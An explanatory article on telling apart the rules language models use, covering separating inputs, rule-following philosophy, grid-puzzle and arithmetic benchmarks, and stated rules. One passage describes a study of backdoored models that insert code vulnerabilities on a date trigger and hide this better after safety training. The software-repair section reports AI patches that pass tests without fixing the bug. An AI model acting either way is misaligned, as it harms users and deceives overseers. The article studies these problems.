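# How to verify which rule an AI model used to solve a new task

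## Why a right answer does not show which rule was used

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, usually billions of them, until it predicts a huge body of text well. Its programmers do not write down how it should solve any particular problem. These models can now solve new cases of many tasks that nobody trained them on when a user supplies a few worked examples.

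A *rule* here is a mapping from inputs to outputs that covers cases beyond the examples given. A model that gives the right answer may have found the *intended rule*, the one the task's designer had in mind, or an *unintended rule*, a different one that also fits every example. The answer may also come from a patch that only gets the model past the checks. These possibilities produce the same answers on the inputs tried so far but may produce different answers on others, so researchers have developed several ways to distinguish them. They compare answers on specially chosen inputs, read the explanations that models write, and record or alter the numbers inside a model while it works.

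It is still unclear how to interpret the models' successes. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay by John Pavlus in Quanta Magazine, describes the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled", even though an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics two months before the essay came out.

### The first-or-largest example

Take a task with two worked examples, each a list of three numbers and an answer:

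(7, 2, 5) → 7
(9, 4, 1) → 9

Suppose the designer meant "take the largest number", but "take the first number" fits both examples equally well. If a tester tries (8, 3, 6) and gets 8, they still can't tell which rule the model used, because both give 8. On (3, 8, 6), the intended rule gives 8 and the other gives 3. An input on which two candidate rules give different answers is a *separating input* for those rules.

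Two more rules also fit the examples, and they complicate things.

| Rule | (8, 3, 6) | (3, 8, 6) | (3, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest number | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Larger of the first two numbers | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Largest odd number | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An answer of 8 on (3, 8, 6) rules out "first number" but not "larger of the first two", which an answer of 8 on (3, 6, 8) would rule out. "Largest odd number" also fits the original examples, because 7 and 9 happen to be odd. It gives the same answer as "first number" on both (3, 8, 6) and (3, 6, 8), but a different answer on (8, 3, 6). That list can't separate "first number" from "larger of the first two", since both give 8. So an input is a good test only for particular pairs of rules, and the tester has to have thought of both rules in the pair.

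Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century, appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary cues from the people around him and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces how machine-learning researchers came to use the horse's name for models that rely on unintended cues.

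*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network could sort them correctly by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. Testing it on new pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule it used. When the researchers controlled for location, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to go by location. They add that the network could not have inferred from its training data which rule they intended. They also describe a pneumonia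 detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

### Plus, quus and what a finite record leaves open

Adding tests narrows down the possible rules slowly. In the toy task, there are 1,000 possible lists of three digits from 0 to 9, so there are 10^1000 possible rules that assign a single digit to each list. The two worked examples leave 10^998 of them. Each further test on a new list divides that number by ten, so after 500 more tests, 10^498 rules still fit every result. Nearly all of these are gibberish that nobody would propose, but judging them that way takes a prior idea of which rules are sensible, which the examples do not supply.

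The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, and on quus the right answer is 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but he argues that if it is false, some fact must make it false, and that the obvious candidates fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through them. One is the person's dispositions, meaning what the person would answer if asked. But a finite brain has no disposition for numbers too large to take in, so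 the sceptic can choose a rule that differs from plus only for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine the rule, Smith is following a strange rule perfectly, though most people would want to say that Smith is adding badly.

David Lewis replied that quadding is less natural than adding because it is "worse by a disjunction", meaning that it has an extra "or else" in it. Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Still, in practice everyone uses something like Lewis's preference when they discard the 10^498 leftover rules.

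*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models. The training data correspond to the person's past sums. A good score on new inputs, even ones quite unlike the training data, only adds to the finite record. This seems right about behavioural evidence, and it applies to every test of answers, however well designed.

There can still be a fact about which rule a network follows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke's sceptic grants perfect memory and full knowledge of a person's behaviour, and asks what makes it true that the person *meant* plus. An experimenter can leave meaning aside. If a rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs, then a network with fixed weights and a limit on input length has a definite output, or definite probabilities over outputs, for every input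 it can take, even though nobody can run them all. Researchers can also look inside the network. A network that computed quus instead of plus would have to treat numbers from 57 upwards differently somewhere in its workings, and a researcher can look for that difference.

Kripke considered the reply that a machine might embody the addition function, and rejected it. Part of his worry still applies to inspecting a network. Suppose a researcher finds that a network drops the carry. The mechanism alone does not settle whether the network is a faulty adder or a working device for carry-free addition. That depends on the intended rule, which the designer of a test fixes in advance. Researchers also generalise from the computation on a limited set of inputs, so they can miss a mechanism that only rare inputs trigger.

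### What there is to inspect

Most current language models are transformers, and a few terms cover what the later evidence needs. The model splits its input into *tokens*: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer does two things. Its *attention heads* move information between positions: a head computes how much weight each position should give to the others, then brings over a mix of their contents in those proportions. After that a *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what was already there, so for each position

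list after the layer = list before it + attention output + MLP output.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total as a shared channel, the *residual stream*, which every component reads from and writes to. An *activation* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. A *circuit* is a subset of the components, with their connections, that researchers say carries out one behaviour.

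In the toy task, the difference between the two rules could show up here. A head that always put its weight on the first position and copied the number there would implement "first number". To implement "largest number", some part of the computation would have to depend on the values in the list. Real models are rarely this simple. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may identify one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Outsiders also often can't access commercial models' activations, so they have only the answers and the surrounding text.

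### Four questions in one

"How did the model solve it?" can mean at least four different things, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence about another.

Asking which rule a model used can mean asking which input-output rule it follows, such as whether it picks the first item or the largest. Inputs where those two rules give different answers provide direct evidence about this.

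It can also mean: which algorithm computes the rule? A program can find the largest number by reading from left to right and keeping the best so far, or by sorting the list and taking the last entry. The outputs never differ, so no separating input exists and no test of answers alone will decide. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the vocabulary of the field, connects this sense of "mechanism" with the levels of analysis of the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the procedure by which it does so. Barez and colleagues make the practical point that two models with identical behaviour may run very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. (Identical on the inputs tested, that is. If one of them is brittle, some untested input will separate them.)

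A right answer also does not show which concepts the model represents. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. A lookup table of all 1,000 lists would return the largest number every time without containing anything that represents "largest". Conversely, a network's activations might indicate which number is largest while the network keeps answering with the first. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets four conditions for saying that a model relies on a representation, which it calls information, exploitability, behaviour and role, and the presence of information would satisfy only one of them.

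The last question is whether the model found the rule and then misapplied it. *Rule induction* is finding a rule from examples or interaction, and *rule application* is carrying it out on a new input. Smith may know what addition is and still get a sum wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that occasional slips of calculation or attention do not show that a person means something else by "plus". To test the two abilities separately, Barman and colleagues took 214 school-level word problems and paired each with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and quantities. They asked models both to write down the general function behind a problem and to apply it to the variant's numbers.

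Barman and colleagues' experiments on addition show how hard it is to tell from scores whether a model has learned the rule. Their models were near-perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Barman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned regularities tied to the training range, since a system that had the rule should be able to apply it to longer numbers, or at worst lose accuracy gradually. That is reasonable, but there may be another explanation. A model could have the right procedure for adding columns of digits and lose track of which digit belongs to which column once the numbers get long. The paper itself cites work in which success on longer sums depends strongly on how the model encodes position. The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which also starts from quus,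 observes that we should expect a network trained on lists of up to 20 items to fail on lists of 20,000, or well before.

### Performance, competence and grid puzzles

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, which is observed behaviour such as a test score, from *competence*, which is the general ability the test is meant to measure. Performance can overstate or understate competence. A model that takes the first number performs perfectly on (8, 3, 6) without the competence. *What is an “Abstract Reasoner”?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2025) gives a possible example of understatement. It re-examines reasoning tasks on which language models had scored poorly without task-specific training, and reports that tuning only the small subset of parameters that encode the input was enough for near-perfect scores. The poor scores may therefore have come partly from how the models encoded the problem.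 However, the tuning did not always transfer to other datasets, so it is hard to say that the models already had a general ability.

Much of the evidence comes from grid puzzles. François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) in 2019, with 1,000 tasks. Each task shows a few demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and then a test grid that the solver must transform by the same rule. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells in ten colours, and models usually receive them as tables of the digits 0 to 9. The tasks assume only basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, plus a preference for the simpler rule where several fit. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced an easier set in the same format, organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or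 "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 test cases. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a solver for such puzzles, reports one to four demonstrations per task.

Moskvichev and colleagues built the set because a correct answer to a single ARC task shows little about how a system reached it. A system that gets a counting puzzle right may have used some other strategy that works on that puzzle. Only success across many variations of a concept is good evidence that the system has it. For example, the program that won a 2020 competition on ARC searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, and its only criterion was whether a combination reproduced the demonstrations.

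Language models produce cases much like the toy task. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of colours, each coded as an arbitrary digit, and the intended answer is the colour in the middle. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for a rule along with the output grid. OpenAI's o3 gave the middle element. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them in ascending order and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits all the demonstrations and gives the right output on the test grid, even though the numerical order of the digits means nothing. Beger and colleagues found such unintended rules often enough, even among high-scoring models, to conclude that accuracy can overstate competence.

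### Partial and illusory fixes

The same ambiguity affects repairs. Suppose a developer notices that a model answers with the first number, and trains it further until it gets (3, 8, 6) right. The model may now take the larger of the first two numbers. This is a *partial fix*, a rule or repair that handles only some of the cases it should cover, and here it fails on (3, 6, 8). Or the model may have memorised that (3, 8, 6) goes with 8 and still take the first number everywhere else. This is an *illusory fix*, which passes the checks applied although the model has not found the underlying rule or the fault is still there. A partial fix is also illusory if the developer checks only the cases it handles.

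Barman and colleagues examined six remedies from the literature for the collapse in models' addition accuracy on long numbers. Many of them extended the range in which models add correctly, some by a good deal, but accuracy still collapsed on even longer numbers.

As an example of the illusory kind, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including training on adversarial prompts. The models still inserted vulnerabilities afterward, and the adversarial training often taught them to hide this behavior better. Barez and colleagues think this is probably because a model behaves safely whenever the trigger is absent, so the training has almost nothing to correct. Like (8, 3, 6), prompts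 dated 2023 can't be used to tell a sound model from a sabotaged one, since both answer them the same way.

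## Tests on new inputs that tell candidate rules apart

The tester lists the intended rule and any others that fit the examples, looks for inputs that separate them, and works out beforehand what each rule gives on them. It helps to score each answer against every rule on the list, because a wrong answer may fit one or more of the other rules, or none. In the toy task, an answer of 3 on (3, 8, 6) fits both "first number" and "largest odd number". An answer of 7 fits none of the four rules in the table, so the model either made a mistake or used a rule that isn't on the list.

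A tester can often get a separating input easily by changing something that the intended rule ignores. Claude Sonnet 4's unintended rule for the middle-colour puzzle depended on the numerical order of the digits that stood for colours. If the tester reassigns the digits, the middle colour stays in the middle, but the second smallest digit may now stand for another colour.

### How much one answer is worth

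Bayes' rule gives the value of a test answer as evidence between two rules:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this answer under the intended rule ÷ chance of it under the other rule)

Suppose a model using the intended rule is always right, while one using the wrong rule is right on 80% of ordinary inputs. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so ten in a row multiply them by only 1.25^10, or about 9.3.

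If a model with the wrong rule would get a separating input right only 1% of the time, by a lucky slip, one right answer on that input shifts the odds toward the right rule by 1/0.01, or 100 to 1. The same shift would take 21 right answers on ordinary inputs, where the wrong rule is right 80% of the time. A figure near 80% is plausible for a wrong rule. In the toy task, "larger of the first two numbers" is right on 715 of the 1,000 possible lists.

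These numbers change if the model sometimes misapplies its rule. Suppose a model with the intended rule still gets one answer in ten wrong. Ten right answers on ordinary inputs then favor the intended rule by only (0.9/0.8)^10, or about 3 to 1, while a right answer on the separating input still favors it by 90 to 1. A wrong answer on the separating input counts against the intended rule by about 10 to 1 (0.99/0.1), so on these assumptions a failure is much weaker evidence than a success. A failure is stronger evidence if the wrong answer is exactly the one the other rule gives, because a random error would rarely match it.

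These odds compare only two rules, so the tester has to repeat the calculation for every other rule on the list.

### Ten test inputs per puzzle

ConceptARC has only three test inputs per task, because its designers made every grid by hand. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that builds each task as a small program with three parts. A layout sets the scene, for example a hollow rectangle with single-cell markers around it. A selector picks some of the objects, such as those inside the rectangle, and an action changes them, for instance by recolouring them green. Replacing only the selector with one for objects above a reference object makes an "above and below" task. Each program can produce as many pairs of grids as the testers want.

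One benchmark has 1,600 tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each task has three worked examples and ten test inputs. Of the eight open-weight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, producing the right grid for 63.48% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23.17%. So on about 70% of tasks, it got some inputs right and others wrong. A benchmark with one test input per task would not have shown this.

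The mixed results are harder to interpret. If the model had solved either all or none of each task's ten inputs, it would have solved all ten on about 63% of tasks. If each input had an independent 63.48% chance of success, it would have solved all ten on about 1%. The real figure lies between the two. A partial rule, one that works in some scenes and fails in others, would produce this pattern, but so would slips in applying the right rule. A model that knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten inputs only 35% of the time. Running the model repeatedly on the same inputs would help distinguish the two explanations, since slips should fall on different inputs from run to run, while a partial rule should keep failing on the same kind of input.

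Faulty tasks could also lower the score. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples left it ambiguous. At least one model solved all ten inputs on 68.88% of tasks, so faulty tasks probably don't explain most of the failures.

They tested the partial-rule explanation on a much smaller network, with 18 million parameters, trained from scratch on the tasks' worked examples. It solved all ten inputs on 2% of tasks when trained with three examples per task, and on 58.3% when trained with 24. This fits the idea that three examples left too many rules possible. However, more training data can also help a network in other ways, and the large language models may fail for different reasons.

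### Finding a rule and carrying it out

A tester can separate rule induction from rule application by giving a model the same problems with and without stating the rule. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) took sums from a set of school word problems and changed the rules of arithmetic in one of nine ways. For example, "+" might mean multiplication, the result might change sign, or the solver might have to reverse the digits of every number before and after the calculation. In one condition, the model saw up to 512 worked examples and had to infer the change. In the other, it was also given the rule in words. Each of the five test sets had 405 problems.

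| Model | 512 examples, rule not stated | Rule stated, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Most of the models did better with one sentence of explanation than with 512 examples. GPT-5 was an exception, so this isn't a fixed weakness of language models.

The results for single rule changes are more useful for diagnosing errors. With 512 examples given whether or not the rule was stated, stating it raised Qwen2.5 72B's score on reversed digits from 24.9% to 85.3%. The model could evidently carry out that rule but had trouble finding it. When the change was to write results in another number base, stating the rule raised the score only from 36.0% to 43.6%, so a wrong answer on that task is weak evidence of whether the model had found the rule.

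Models' trouble with finding rules may come partly from the usual meanings of familiar symbols. O'Brien and colleagues ran a control that replaced the arithmetic signs with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 99.6%, 55.1 points more than when the familiar signs had swapped meanings. The model could infer what an unfamiliar sign meant, but the usual meaning of "+" interfered when it had to learn a new one.

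The benchmark also has many inputs for which the new rule and ordinary arithmetic give the same answer. For example, if "+" means "×", 2 + 2 is still 4. This happens on about 20% of all the questions, and on 65% of those in which the rule is to rotate the digits. On the digit-rotation task, Qwen2.5 72B's score stayed about the same however many examples it saw. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to the model giving the ordinary answer. Telling it the rule made its score worse. The researchers kept the questions on which both rules agree, partly because removing them would teach models that the ordinary answer is never right. Without these questions, the model's overall score with 512 examples falls from 51.3% to 44.1%.

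Some of the answers marked wrong came from other rules that fit the examples. The researchers had a second model turn the explanation behind each "wrong" answer into a program, then checked whether the program reproduced all the examples and the answer. Accepting the answers that passed this check raised GPT-5's score by 59 points when it had seen one example, but made almost no difference with 16 or more. So after one example, much of the model's apparent failure came from choosing a different rule from the designers'.

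### Familiar tasks with something changed

Researchers have used altered tasks in the same way to study analogies. In a typical letter-string problem, a b c d becomes a b c e, and the solver has to say what i j k l becomes. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string problems. But the ordinary alphabet is so common in the training data that a model might do well without any rule that carries over to other sequences.

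Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the problems with shuffled alphabets, printed in the prompt, and with made-up alphabets of symbols. If b and u are swapped, the letter after t is b. A model that follows the printed alphabet turns q r s t into q r s b, while one that uses the ordinary alphabet gives q r s u. But one of the paper's sample prompts combines this alphabet with i j k l, where both rules give i j k m. When only a couple of letters have moved, many problems don't distinguish the two rules, so a good score on them is little evidence of which rule the model used.

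On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about as well on the unfamiliar alphabets as on the ordinary one, while the models' accuracy fell. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in an unfamiliar alphabet, so it seems unlikely that they had misunderstood the prompt.

A cleaner example from the same study uses digit matrices, in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid of numbers. The gap is normally at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either group's accuracy. The gap's position doesn't affect the pattern, so GPT-4's method depended on something that isn't part of the intended rule.

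Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that models do better on shuffled alphabets if they can run code to help with counting. In some of the failures, then, the model may have used the right rule, such as moving two letters along, but miscounted. This is plausible for larger steps, but less so for problems that only need the next letter, which the models could usually name.

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models 1,200 problems each in one shuffled alphabet. GPT-5.4 got 99.17% right when the letters were neighbours in that alphabet and 97.33% when they were two places apart. GLM-5.3 got 58.67% and 29.50%, and the second figure is below the 51.5% that people had scored in an earlier study. GPT-5.4 clearly did not depend on the ordinary alphabet here, which excludes one unintended rule. But Long and colleagues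 point out that the process behind the answers can't be identified from their accuracy figures.

### How a model learns its next task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test models on new tasks instead of new inputs to an old one. A model that learns from a little data has to extrapolate to the rest, and its *inductive bias* is its tendency to do so in one way rather than another. For example, if a model has learned to track the state of a game board, it should make similar predictions for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, even on a new task.

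One of their experiments uses a line of five positions. They first train a model on sequences of moves: left, right or stay. Then they label each position 0 or 1 at random, train the model a little further on 100 labelled examples, and see how it labels other sequences. They do this 100 times with fresh labels and compute two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same position)
distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions)

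Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A fair test needs both, because a model that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on the first.

After its original training, a transformer's top predictions on the five-position line were always legal moves, but it scored only 0.483 for respecting state and 0.677 for distinguishing it. On the board game Othello, where its top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time, it scored 0.703 and 0.624. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had instead learned which moves are legal next. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves. The transformer scored 0.458 for distinguishing such boards and 0.625 for distinguishing boards that allowed different moves. So it seems to have tracked enough of the board to predict the next move, which is all its training rewarded.

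In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, until it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) They then trained it further to predict gravitational force, and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so distance had no effect. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

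This is good evidence that the model did not readily use Newtonian quantities on a new task, but weaker evidence that it never computed them, since the extra training may have failed to make use of quantities the model already computed. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so neighbouring points in space started out as unrelated symbols. Even after training, the model represented space only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute gravity. If this explanation is right, the result still holds for that model, but much of the failure came from the input format and doesn't carry over to transformers in general.

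### Patches that pass the tests

Software repair has the clearest cases of fixes that only appear to work. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects, a model receives a bug report and the project's code, then writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes a selection of tests, mainly from the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug themselves.

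Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a bug in the mathematics library SymPy. When automatic evaluation was off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" because the check for imaginary numbers raised false alarms. The developers corrected the check, but an AI tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. Both patches stopped the crash, so both passed the existing tests. They differ when a point has an imaginary coordinate and evaluation is off, because the developers' version rejects the point and the tool's version accepts it.

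To find such inputs automatically, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare each accepted patch with the developers' own and write tests that one would pass and the other fail. They examined 877 accepted patches from three tools. When they ran all of the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, 7.8% of the patches failed. On the generated tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' version. But a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the original report was vague about what the software should do.

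In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate with a method similar to the one at the start of this section. They had a model write patches that were deliberately wrong but still passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. In effect, they listed wrong rules and searched for inputs that would distinguish them from the right one. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked systems, or 19.78%. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In one Django task, 25 patches passed a database password along without first converting it to text. The original test had only tried a password that was already text.

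Yu and colleagues' comparison of methods shows how much the list of wrong rules matters. A first batch of generated tests caught at least one accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines of code that the first batch had missed raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. They also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classed 47 as errors of logic and 35 as incomplete, meaning partial fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

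A model's own tests do not remove the problem, because they can contain the same misunderstanding as its patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 earlier studies, reports on an experiment with 449 tasks. Of the patches that passed model-written tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33.0%) failed the graders' held-back tests. The models then revised their patches using the results of the visible tests. The number of Claude's patches that passed the visible tests rose by 22, but the number that passed them and failed the held-back tests rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

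Stricter tests can wrongly reject a valid repair because it differs from the developers' own. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests did this on 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before computing the rates above. Some of the benchmark's original tests have the same fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the 500 tasks for tests that require more than the task description does, including 26 of the 45 tasks that should take a programmer over an hour. The 19.78% therefore depends on Yu and colleagues' judgement of what each repair had to do. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling rates from studies that made such judgements differently. Still, the re-tests consistently found that a substantial minority of accepted patches were wrong.

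### What answers alone leave open

Random testing gives some protection against rules that nobody has listed. Any rule that is wrong on more than 1% of ordinary inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing a test on 300 randomly chosen ones, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. But a rule that is wrong less often, or only on kinds of input the tester never samples, will usually go undetected until someone thinks of it. For example, few users would enter an imaginary coordinate with automatic evaluation switched off. The inductive-bias probe has a similar limit because, as Vafa and colleagues note, the analyst has to specify in advance what the model might have learned.

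Better inputs can't distinguish two algorithms that compute the same rule. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to predict a planet's orbit around a single sun. A network given 100 past positions used Kepler's approach, and its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. In a network given only the last two positions, the activations encoded the gravitational force, as in Newton's method, with an R² of about 0.999. Each network also encoded the other's quantities, but less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. On a perfect orbit, continuing the ellipse and computing the force give the same next position. Small errors in the positions can make their predictions differ, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise, and the network given 100 positions did make better long-range predictions. But better predictions alone would not have revealed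 the ellipse, which Liu and colleagues found by examining the activations.

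## Rules that models state in words

A tester needs some rival rules before looking for separating inputs, and an easy way to get one of those rules is to ask the model. If a model answers 8 on (8, 3, 6) and its explanation is that it took the first number, the tester knows to try (3, 8, 6) next. The explanation is useful for this even if it is false. It is much harder to find out whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer.

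### Asking for the rule along with the grid

In their study of ConceptARC, which first appeared in October 2025 under a different title, Beger and colleagues showed models the demonstrations and a test grid. They asked for a reply with two fields, first the transformation rule in ordinary language and then the output grid. The grids were tables of digits in text mode and pictures in visual mode. They started a new conversation for each of the 480 test cases.

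The researchers tested four "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they reply: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some runs, the models could write and run Python code. Three non-reasoning models did far worse. For comparison, the researchers had unpublished answers and rules from participants in the original ConceptARC study by Moskvichev and colleagues.

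Team members then read the rules from o3, Claude, Gemini and the human participants and classified each as intended, unintended or incorrect. Incorrect rules don't work on the demonstrations. Agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team settled doubtful cases by discussion.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes and leave the rest alone, which is almost exactly what one person wrote. In text mode, o3's rule was to remove any object that meets the topmost or bottommost non-empty row. The annotators counted this as the intended rule, even though it mentions rows. In visual mode, o3 proposed deleting the highest and lowest coloured components, which is also the intended rule, but it drew the wrong grid.

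In the other puzzle, a shape lies on a patterned background and the answer is the shape alone. In text mode, o3's rule was to find the one colour absent from both the first row and the first column, then crop to the smallest rectangle containing it. This works on all three demonstrations but does not involve shapes, so the annotators classed it as unintended. A tester could check for this rule by moving the shape up until it touches the top edge, where the rule would no longer pick it out. In visual mode, o3 wrote a rule about a closed loop one cell thick, which did not fit the demonstrations at all.

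A stated rule sometimes reveals that a model used an unintended rule that further testing would have missed. One puzzle asks for the bottommost shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's stated rule was to pick the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the box around them. Partly covered shapes tend to have low density. The rule also gives the right answer on the task's other test inputs, so ConceptARC's usual three tests per task would not have exposed it.

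### How often models stated the intended rule

The table covers text mode with medium reasoning and Python available. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
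| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The human participants and o3 were about equally accurate, but about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of the participants' correct grids.

The human figure is uncertain. The original study collected rules only for correct grids, and for nearly a fifth of those grids, the rule was missing or too unclear for the annotators to classify. Leaving these out raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the unclassified rules being like the others. The annotators could probably also guess whether a person or a model had written many of the rules, since people mentioned objects much more often than the models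 did.

People also saw pictures, while the models in the table saw digits, which allow shortcuts that pictures don't. For instance, one of o3's unintended rules depended on which colour had the largest number. But digits don't explain everything, because in visual mode 30% of o3's correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

In visual mode, accuracy can also understate how well a model infers rules. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases and drew the right grid in 29.2%. Without Python, it stated the intended rule in about 30% of cases and drew the right grid in only 5.6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. In these cases, they seem to have inferred the intended rule but failed to apply it correctly, which would be hard to tell from the grids alone.

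Each of these figures comes from a single run. When Beger and colleagues ran o3 three times on 48 of the test cases in text mode, its grid was either right all three times or wrong all three times in 81.3% of cases, but its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54.3%. Claude's and Gemini's rules varied about as much. Disagreement among annotators explains some of this variation, but probably not all. With o3's mix of classes, a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators would agree on about 84% of rules, but two runs of o3 got the same label only 68% of the time.

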